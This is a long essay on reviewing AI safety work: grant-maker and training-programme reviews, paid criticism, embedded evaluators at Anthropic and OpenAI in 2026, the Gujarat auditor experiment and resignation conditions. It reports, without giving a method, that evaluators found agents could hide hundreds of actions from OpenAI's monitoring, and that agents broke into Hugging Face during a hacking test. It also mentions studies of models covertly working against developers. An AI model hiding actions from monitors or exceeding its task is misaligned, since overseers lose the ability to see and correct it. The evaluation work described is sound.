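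Reviewers should list possible harms separately from the ways the project could fail, because a project that works exactly as planned may still do harm. Besides faster AI progress, the list might include a false sense of security that leads to an earlier release, or the loss of scarce researchers from better work.

At least one reviewer should already have argued in public that this kind of work does harm. A critic of the project should nominate that reviewer, because a team that picks its own sceptic will tend to pick a mild one. Each reviewer should also write down at the start what evidence would change their mind, because a review is uninformative if the reviewer would have rejected or approved any project.

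Reviewers from outside the field may do better than insiders expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared experts on catastrophic risks with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This is a reason not to limit review to specialists, though it doesn't settle who is right about risks decades away.

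Before any results arrive, the funder, the team and the reviewers should agree in writing on what evidence would count against the project and what will happen if it appears. People judge more fairly before they know which answer suits them, as in the lawsuit experiments. The reviewers should publish their report with the team's reply, so that readers can see which criticisms the team accepts.

### Reviews of grant-makers

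Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, began in 2023 to review the grant-makers and charity evaluators whose advice it passes on. It chose which ones to review partly by surveying 16 fundraising organisations, and its own researchers did the reviews. Two of the six reviews that year covered funds that support AI safety, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund.

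Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, disclosed the second reviewer's ties to the fund. Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022 and written its publicity, and it belonged to the same legal entity as Longview. It stopped the publicity work partway through the review. The review took about 10 researcher-days for each organisation evaluated, including planning. The researchers saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or grant investigations, and only one case in which Longview had thoroughly considered a grant and then not funded it.

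Townsend also noted that experts in this field often disagree about whether a grant is positive or negative. Longview's standard form for investigating a grant covers its downsides, which the reviewers counted in the fund's favour. But one of the main reasons Giving What We Can recommended the fund was that it knew of no clearly better way to donate to reduce catastrophic risks. Comparing funds can't reveal a harm that they all share. One fund would still come out best even if safety research in general sped up AI and did more harm than good.

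Giving What We Can recommended both funds in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) and split the money from its Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. It also asked the Long-Term Future Fund to keep better records of why it makes grants, which any later reviewer would need.

These reviews can end in a refusal. In *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), Giving What We Can declined, for the time being, to recommend the charities favoured by the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that ranks charities by their effect on wellbeing. In a published reply, the institute accepted many of the criticisms, disputed a comparison with malaria charities and said what it planned to improve. In the same round, Giving What We Can found that GiveWell, a much larger charity evaluator, had made progress on all three weaknesses identified in 2023. However, the round included nobody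 who funds AI safety.

Giving What We Can had planned to review the two catastrophic-risk funds again, but both are now closing. Longview Philanthropy's fund has granted more than $3.5 million since 2022 and will make one final round of grants, according to its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page. EA Funds, which ran the other, has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund that has a new team and a somewhat different scope. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), its researchers approached eight candidates for review in 2026, and only a nuclear weapons fund was ready. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to a review in early 2027.

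As of October 2026, Giving What We Can has no up-to-date review of any AI safety fund. It will therefore hold at least part of what donors give to its Risks and Resilience Fund from October onwards until the 2027 reviews are finished, and it says those reviews may not find a fund it can rely on. Holding the money back does harm if good projects go short in the meantime, but it gives grant-makers a reason to open their files.

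### Reviews of training programmes

AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme that Remmelt Ellen helps to run, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess its impact. Arb's early finding was that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. Critics in an online discussion objected that the organisers had chosen and paid the reviewers. One wrote that people rarely make strong public criticisms of whoever is paying them. An organiser answered that the payment was a one-off and that they had asked for an honest evaluation. The critic replied that consultants still feel indebted and have other clients to consider. Arb took some care by giving the main job to someone with no connection to the camp, although another of its staff had taken part in early editions. The critic is probably right that reviewers are generally less critical of whoever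 pays them, and a field experiment with pollution auditors in India supports the worry.

The measure counts each new researcher as a gain, but by Ellen's own argument against safety research at AI companies, a graduate who joins one should count as a loss. One outside judgment of the camp did lead to a decision. An assessor for the Long-Term Future Fund recommended against a grant after finding that only a few of the projects planned for an upcoming edition were promising. The assessor judged the quality of the projects but gave no view on whether the camp did harm.

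MATS, a larger fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, studies its own alumni. MATS (2024) received replies from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46%. Of these, 78% said they were working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and one person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities. Safety staff at AI companies generally put themselves in the alignment group. If one in ten of the roughly 85 people who didn't reply worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni of those programmes would be about 6%.

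The survey asked whether MATS had had any negative effects, but only on respondents' own jobs and publications. One respondent went further, writing that they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and that the chance this change was for the good was under 70%. A future survey could ask everyone for the same estimate.

In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported what participants thought they would otherwise have done. About a quarter might have done alignment research on their own without a mentor, and about a fifth might have worked at a technology company outside alignment. These answers help set a baseline, but like those in the alumni survey, they are self-reported. MATS (2026), an analysis of a later survey, warns that the people who reply tend to be engaged and successful. It suggests treating the answers as an upper limit on how much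 good the programme does.

### Critics who appoint themselves

One former participant told MATS that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS. MATS listed this among its impacts. The impact is positive only if such testing does good, and *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a critical review posted on a forum, argues that it doesn't.

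Apollo had published its theory of change, the reasoning that connects its work to a safer world. The theory's first two assumptions were that regulations would require independent audits of AI models and would require action when a test gave worrying results. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* replies that such regulations don't exist and that work on testing draws effort away from getting them passed. If so, testing may delay the laws that would make it useful.

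The claim about existing law is easy to check, though it may become outdated as laws change. The claim about lost effort is harder to check, because it requires knowing whether people who now design tests would otherwise campaign for regulation, and whether they would be good at it. A machine-learning engineer may make a poor lobbyist. Test results might also help persuade legislators. Still, this is a review of whether the work does more good than harm, and it was possible because Apollo had written down its assumptions.

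Uninvited critics can ask questions that a commissioned reviewer might avoid. But they choose their own targets, may have rival projects, and see only what is public, and no one has to respond to them. An organisation could improve on this with little effort by promising a written answer to the strongest outside criticism it receives each year, as chosen by someone else.

### Paying for criticism

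Open Philanthropy (2023) tried paying outsiders to challenge its views. The grant-maker, now called Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 for six essays in its AI Worldviews Contest. Entrants had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. Its own employees judged the essays, and it kept their names secret so that nobody could write to suit a particular judge's known opinions. Judges gave two-thirds of the marks for considerations that changed their beliefs and the rest for clarifying the concepts.

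*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six prize winners from 135 entries, most of them more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. One winning entry argued that interest rates show no sign of markets expecting transformative AI, and another that deceptive behaviour by AI is less than 1% likely by default. Open Philanthropy funds work on AI risk, and it deserves some credit for paying people to argue that the risk was small.

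However, the contest did not review the funder's impact, because neither question was about the funder's grants. If catastrophe were less likely, successful safety research would be less valuable, so there would be less benefit to weigh against any speeding up of AI. Entrants could argue this, but they could not expect marks for it.

The effect on the judges also seems to have been small. Schukraft told readers that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". One reader asked which estimates had changed and why, and another complained that nobody could tell which arguments the judges had found useful. Open Philanthropy had published the range of the judges' estimates beforehand, about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. If it had collected and published the same estimates again after the judging, readers could have seen whether the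 criticism had changed them.

Schukraft gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, calling it the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. By then, Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research. The tournament ended before those grants, and Open Philanthropy did not specifically fund it, but the institute will have more funding to lose the next time it challenges Open Philanthropy's views.

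### A two-year project with a stopping rule

Suppose a nonprofit receives $2 million to develop a method that keeps AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) from going beyond their instructions. The project runs from January 2027 to December 2028. The method is meant to reduce dangerous actions by agents, but it could also speed up their release if obedient agents are easier to sell. The funder pays $1 million at the start and withholds the rest until a review on 15 January 2028.

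The project has three reviewers. One has argued in print that such work does harm, one is a statistician from outside AI, and one works on AI safety but has never taken money from the funder or the nonprofit. Each gets a fixed fee in advance. Before the project starts, the reviewers agree with the team and the funder on three warning signs.

| Warning sign | Evidence | Threshold by the end of 2027 |
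|---|---|---|
| The method makes agents more capable | Every three months, an outside tester runs the same model with and without the method on 1,000 ordinary office tasks | Success rises by at least 5 percentage points in any test |
| Companies use it only to improve products | The reviewers write to every company that has adopted it | At least two companies use it, and none can name a release that it delayed, restricted or changed |
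| It displaces other precautions | The reviewers read the safety reports that companies publish with new models | One company gives the method as a reason for loosening another safeguard |

The tester sends the results to the reviewers before the team sees them. If the team cancels a test, the reviewers count the first sign as present.

The 5-point threshold allows for chance variation. If the model succeeds at about half the tasks, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A method with no effect on ability would then reach the threshold by chance about 1.3% of the time in a single test, and at least once in four tests about 5% of the time.

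Suppose the three signs are independent, and each has a 5% chance of appearing if the project is harmless and a 50% chance if it is harmful. At least one sign would then appear in 14% of harmless projects and 88% of harmful ones, while two or more would appear in less than 1% of harmless projects and half of harmful ones. A reviewer who began with a 20% chance that the project was harmful should raise it to about 41% after seeing exactly one sign or 95% after two or more, and lower it to 4% after seeing none.

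One sign should therefore lead to a hearing, at which the team explains itself in writing and the reviewers vote on the second $1 million. After two signs, the money should stop unless all three reviewers vote to release it. In practice the 95% is too high, because the signs are not really independent and one enthusiastic company could produce all of them. The 4% is too low, because some harms would produce none. For example, none of the three signs might appear if the project mainly made an AI company look responsible to new recruits.

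The reviewers publish their decision within a month, along with the test results and the team's reply. The funder should also promise the staff six months' pay if the project stops early. Otherwise the people who know most about the project's faults will lose their income if their reports end it.

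## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

The reviewers of that two-year project would see only what the tester, the team and the companies sent them. An embedded evaluator works inside the AI company and can look for evidence that nobody thought to send or that someone preferred to withhold. How far outsiders can trust the result depends largely on the contract, which determines who picks and pays the evaluator, what the evaluator may see, which staff they may question, who can remove material from the report, and what other business the evaluator and the company may do together.

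### From testing models to working inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluation mostly meant testing a model shortly before its release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that it had given METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs both early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. Evaluators with this kind of access can see how a model behaves, but not what the company rewarded during training, which incidents its monitoring missed or how managers decided to release the model.

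In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report and a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. The review went much further than a test before release, although Anthropic still chose which documents to share.

Embedded evaluators agree on a scope with the company, which gives them desks, work computers and accounts on internal systems. They read training records and transcripts of what AI agents did, run their own experiments on unreleased models and question staff. They then write a report and publish it after the company removes confidential material.

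METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to attack the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the computers they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every flaw they found that affected the safeguards in use, but they had not checked the fixes.

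Evaluators also need enough time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. Reuters reported that they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they would have had to write their report from an incomplete record.

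The three evaluators couldn't read everything even in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) A contract should therefore specify working days as well as access, and allow the evaluator to ask for more.

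### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. He wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment for his company that day, using the phrase "employee-like access". OpenAI added a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

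In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it did not specify how companies should conduct the evaluations, so a company could probably satisfy it with a much weaker arrangement than either chief executive had promised.

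Evaluators published an open letter that month with their own minimum conditions: control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

The negotiations were difficult despite the companies' pledges. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. The sources were anonymous, but Reuters also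 saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

One proposal in these talks would have barred an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would help protect secrets, but the evaluator would depend on a single company for access, which would give that company more influence over the report.

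### What evaluators may see and whom they may question

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have offices and computers at the company and, according to Reuters, roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture (the models' internal design), though the French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture, after internal approval, when a question requires it. Clubic also reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague.

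OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, each with a narrower task. Zvi Mowshowitz described them on his blog, thezvi:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success).
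- Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which develops tools for inspecting the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

METR can set its own priorities within its part of the work, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was smaller than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.

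The strongest complaints concern conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI must approve in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

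Prior approval matters because evaluators often don't know what to look for. Suppose ten employees know about a hidden problem, and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it in a private conversation. An evaluator who could talk privately to all ten would have a 65% chance of hearing about it. If the company approves only two of them, and each has a 5% chance of mentioning it because the company knows they are talking to the evaluator, the evaluator's chance falls to about 10%. These figures are invented, but METR had good reason to include private staff interviews in the terms it proposed in October.

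Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. The three may have a grievance, but the published terms support their main point. Evaluators get much less access than an employee has, since they stay for a few weeks or months, work with pre-approved colleagues, and cannot use Slack. Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the four projects as useful. He pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

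### Who can change the report

A company can influence what readers learn from an outside evaluation without changing its conclusions. Anthropic has three tiers of access and publication rights for outside evaluators. Those in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact what they write. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only organisation in it.

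In the upper two tiers, Anthropic cannot veto findings, and its redactions must fall within narrow categories it defines in advance. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information. This right gives the company a reason to redact less, since readers will wonder what a disputed passage contained. Neither METR nor Redwood had this right in the summer pilot at OpenAI.

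Apollo has some similar protection at OpenAI. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact anything merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce has a more serious restriction, because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These models may be more capable than any on sale, and the public has no other way to test them.

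Redaction can make an evaluator's conclusion harder for readers to check, even when the evaluator is free to reach its own, as METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic shows. METR had studied the company's internal data and interviewed staff since August. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal.

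Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the company's reasons for the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what was driving the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster. This argument is reasonable, but it also suits the company. Readers can't tell how much of the redacted text was dangerous to publish and how much was only valuable to competitors.

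Redactions on this scale can be avoided. METR was able to state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. But the question in November was how fast a company is improving its models and why, which is much closer to the company's trade secrets.

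McCandlish described the November report as separate from the embedded programme, and METR's embedded team doesn't seem to have published anything of its own as of late November 2026. METR's *Updates* page lists two other reviews since the October announcement, each covering one section of Anthropic's August risk report. It is too early to know how often METR will use its right to dispute redactions.

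Evaluators may also soften a report themselves. METR and Redwood stood by the findings in their Hugging Face report, but revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They disclosed that concern about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted it. That concern was sensible, because evaluators can't investigate a company that won't let them in. But it means that even an evaluator who takes no money can risk losing access by being too critical.

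### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's stated criteria for choosing them include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it free access to their models.

Accenture fits these criteria less well. Anthropic named the consulting firm in September as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture would probably not qualify under the open letter's rule against other significant business. Faculty's staff may still do careful technical work,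 but a harsh report could damage a partnership that is worth more to Accenture than the evaluation.

Other evaluators have commercial interests. Apollo Research excuses staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest, but its *About Apollo* page also advertises Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI agents, so the organisation itself has a product to sell. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI is the company's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compared its role to contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but helping a company debug its training is a different job from reporting on the company to the public.

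Ties to the same movement can create a conflict of interest even when no money is involved. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic, because both have ties to the AI safety movement. These ties do not show that METR has been lenient, and its November finding was unflattering to a company whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace. Investors may have welcomed the finding more, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. But people from the same movement may share assumptions that neither side thinks to question, such as that safety-minded people should build the most advanced models.

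### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Nobody has tested experimentally how the way evaluators are chosen and paid affects their reports on AI companies. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this effect with auditors of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the law there had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its air and water pollution.

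The system had strict formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. This suggests that many auditors didn't take all the measurements.

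The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system, in which they changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
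4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the study, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old system, where auditors didn't know this might happen. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Auditors under the reformed system were 23 percentage points less likely to report false compliance, a fall of 80%. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under each, so it did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with more honest ones.

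Suppose half of all readings were really above the limit, and auditors never reported a clean plant as dirty. Under the old system, false reports made up 29% of all readings, so 58% of the readings above the limit would have passed as clean. A clean report would then have had an evidential weight of 1 / 0.58, or about 1.7, and raised a reader's confidence that the plant was clean from 50% to 63%. With false reports at 6% of all readings, the weight rises to about 8.3, and a clean report raises that confidence to 89%.

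Pollution at the reformed plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and it fell most at the dirtiest plants. The researchers presume that plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it reserved its harshest penalties for the plants furthest over the limit.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would benefit from a reputation for leniency. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, random assignment wouldn't make auditors measure. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped by themselves.

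### Comparing the auditors with AI evaluators

| Feature | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | AI companies, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | The plant chooses | Researchers assign at random | The company chooses |
| Payment | The plant pays, at a price it can bargain over | A central fund pays a flat fee | METR takes no fee; Anthropic pays Accenture directly |
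| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Another body repeats 20% of readings | No regular system |
| Reward for accuracy | None, though false reports risk decertification | Higher pay in the second year | Reputation only |
| Penalty after a bad result | Fine or closure, if the regulator acts | The same, with better evidence | Mostly publicity |

METR's unpaid work avoids the most obvious fault of the old system in Gujarat. But the companies still choose whether to bring in METR, Apollo or Accenture, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some of the same reason to be lenient. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up in return for their privileged access.

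Random assignment would be difficult in AI because few organisations have the necessary skills, but it would not be impossible. A public body could keep a list of, say, six evaluators that have passed security checks, and draw one by lot for each company. The company could object to a specific conflict of interest but not pick a replacement. Over the years, the same evaluator would work for rival companies, which companies already fear. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly addresses this by preventing even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work.

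Paying evaluators centrally looks easier. Companies could contribute to a fund that pays evaluators a fixed fee, whatever they conclude. Anthropic believes that the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this work.

Random re-checks work best when a report contains many separate measurements. If each reading has a 20% chance of being re-checked, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten falsified readings will be re-checked. An AI evaluator may reach only one main conclusion, which a 20% sample would miss four times out of five. A second team should therefore examine every main conclusion and randomly sample only the transcripts and experiments behind it.

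A second team with clearance could also read the unredacted version of METR's heavily redacted November report and tell the public whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Some of the checks would be fairly simple. Anthropic's scores on benchmark tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and another team could recalculate that figure from the same data. Checking METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration would be much harder. METR considers that number very uncertain, and its staff and Anthropic's have doubts about how to interpret the evidence. Two honest teams could disagree about the estimate, whereas a pollution reading has a right answer that a second visit can roughly recover.

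Making evaluation compulsory will solve only part of the problem. From January 2028, a new Illinois law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But if developers can choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat, where audits were also compulsory.

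### Which premises the findings can overturn

Embedded evaluators assess risks, incidents and safeguards. Their job doesn't include deciding whether the company, or one of its safety teams, does more good than harm, but they can test some of the premises behind that judgment. For example, a researcher who helps build a company's system for monitoring its AI agents might think the work is net positive for four reasons.

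The first is that the monitoring catches most dangerous behaviour. An embedded evaluator can disprove this directly. During the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found a way agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. A researcher who had relied on that system should have become less confident that it reduced the risk, at least until someone independent had confirmed the repairs.

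The researcher may also believe that managers act on warnings. To check that, an evaluator has to see why the company delayed or approved releases, which technical tests don't reveal. METR may report on Anthropic's practices, so it could learn whether safety results changed any decisions there. Transluce hopes to do a second assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, with information on how test results affect releases. If the evaluator found that no warning had ever changed a release, the researcher would have to take the suspicion of safety-washing much more seriously.

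The third reason is that the company is not speeding up AI very much. METR's November report bears on this, and its result surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration either. A finding that contradicts the evaluators' expectations deserves more weight, since they were not trying to confirm what they already believed. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic had promised to publish its own analysis of where it stood.

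But METR compared Anthropic's progress with its past progress, not with what would have happened without Anthropic. If Anthropic's competitors have sped up just as much for their own reasons, its faster progress may have brought powerful AI little closer. If they sped up because Anthropic did, the harm could be larger than one would estimate from Anthropic's figures alone. An evaluator inside one company cannot tell which is true.

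The researcher's last reason is that a less careful company would replace this one if it closed. Evaluators cannot settle that from transcripts, training records or staff interviews. Nor can they settle how the company affects legislation, where talented people choose to work, or competitors' willingness to take risks. These effects happen outside the company and depend on what other people would have done.

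Suppose the researcher thinks the company has an 80% chance of being net positive if its safeguards work and a 30% chance if they don't, and is 90% sure that they work. The overall chance is then

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%.

If an evaluator finds serious flaws and the researcher's confidence in the safeguards falls to 40%, the chance of a net positive impact falls to 50%. If the evaluator finds nothing wrong and confidence rises to 99%, the chance rises only to about 80%. With these numbers, even the most favourable report on safeguards could not raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about competition and politics. A company that cites a clean evaluation as proof that it does good claims more than the evaluator tested.

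Evaluators could learn a little more about the effects of competition by working across several companies, as METR did in its early 2026 pilot, which covered four. A similar study could compare the companies' internal records of release decisions to see how often one company shortened its safety tests because another was about to launch a model. If this happened regularly, it would be evidence that each company makes the others less careful. Evaluators still wouldn't know how the others would behave if one company had never existed.

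Evaluators are also badly placed to judge the effects of their own presence, since their jobs depend on the answer. AI companies promote embedded evaluation as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing down. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* raised the worry that testing delays regulation, and a favourable report from inside a company could add to the delay even if every finding in it is correct.

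## Conditions for resigning, written down in advance

A researcher may read an embedded evaluator's report that their company's safeguards don't work and still find a reason to stay. Perhaps the flaw looks fixable, or the next model seems a better moment to decide. A resignation condition is like a project's stopping rule. Before there is any bad news, the researcher writes down which event would make them leave. Later, they only have to check whether that event has happened. Otherwise they would have to judge the company's whole record again, with their salary and friendships at stake.

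A written condition also helps against gradual change. Suppose a company tests a new model for ten weeks before release, then cuts the testing period by 20% for each later model, to 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1 weeks. Each cut looks modest compared with the previous release, but an employee who wrote on joining "I will leave if testing ever takes less than five weeks" has committed to resigning after the fourth.

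The lawsuit experiments suggest that the best time to write the condition is before taking a side, which here means before accepting the job. Someone with a job offer already has something to gain, but they don't yet have colleagues to disappoint or years of work to defend, and they can still negotiate.

### The parts of a usable condition

The pledge "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously" would hardly ever oblige anyone to resign, because a company that drops one precaution can usually point to another it has added. The table restates the same worry as a condition that someone else could check.

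| Part | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Event | The company releases a model without a safeguard that its safety policy of 1 January 2027 requires, according to its own published report or an embedded evaluator's. Deleting the requirement from the policy also counts. |
| Date | The condition runs until 31 December 2028. The author then renews it, rewrites it or lets it lapse. |
| Action | The author gives notice within 30 days and publishes the condition. |
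| Holder | A friend who has never worked for an AI company and owns no shares in one keeps the text. Every three months the friend asks whether the event has happened, and the friend decides unclear cases. |
| Exceptions | The company withdraws the model within 14 days. Illness or a visa problem extends the deadline by up to 90 days. |
| Changes | The author can change the text only in writing, and the change takes effect after 60 days. The holder keeps every version. |

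Exceptions to a resignation condition have to be as specific as the event that triggers it. "Unless I can do more good by staying" would cancel the condition, because self-serving bias distorts that judgment. To check the wording, the author can send it to three people with five invented events and ask which events would meet the condition. If they disagree, the wording needs more work.

The author should also write down how likely the event seems, because a promise to resign over something they give a 1% chance commits them to very little. If they put the chance at 90%, they should ask why they are taking the job.

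Some important events, such as managers secretly overruling a safety team, can't be independently checked by outsiders, including whoever holds the written conditions. But if an employee has published a condition about such an event, their staying gives outsiders some evidence that it hasn't happened. Suppose there is a 20% chance that managers overrule the team in a given year. An employee with a published condition would leave in 70% of the cases where this happened, and in 5% of the cases where it didn't, for unrelated reasons. If the employee is still there at the end of the year, an outsider should lower the 20% to about 7%. If an employee with no condition would leave in only 15% of the cases where it happened, and in the same 5% of the cases where it didn't, their staying should lower it only to about 18%.

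### What employees have committed to

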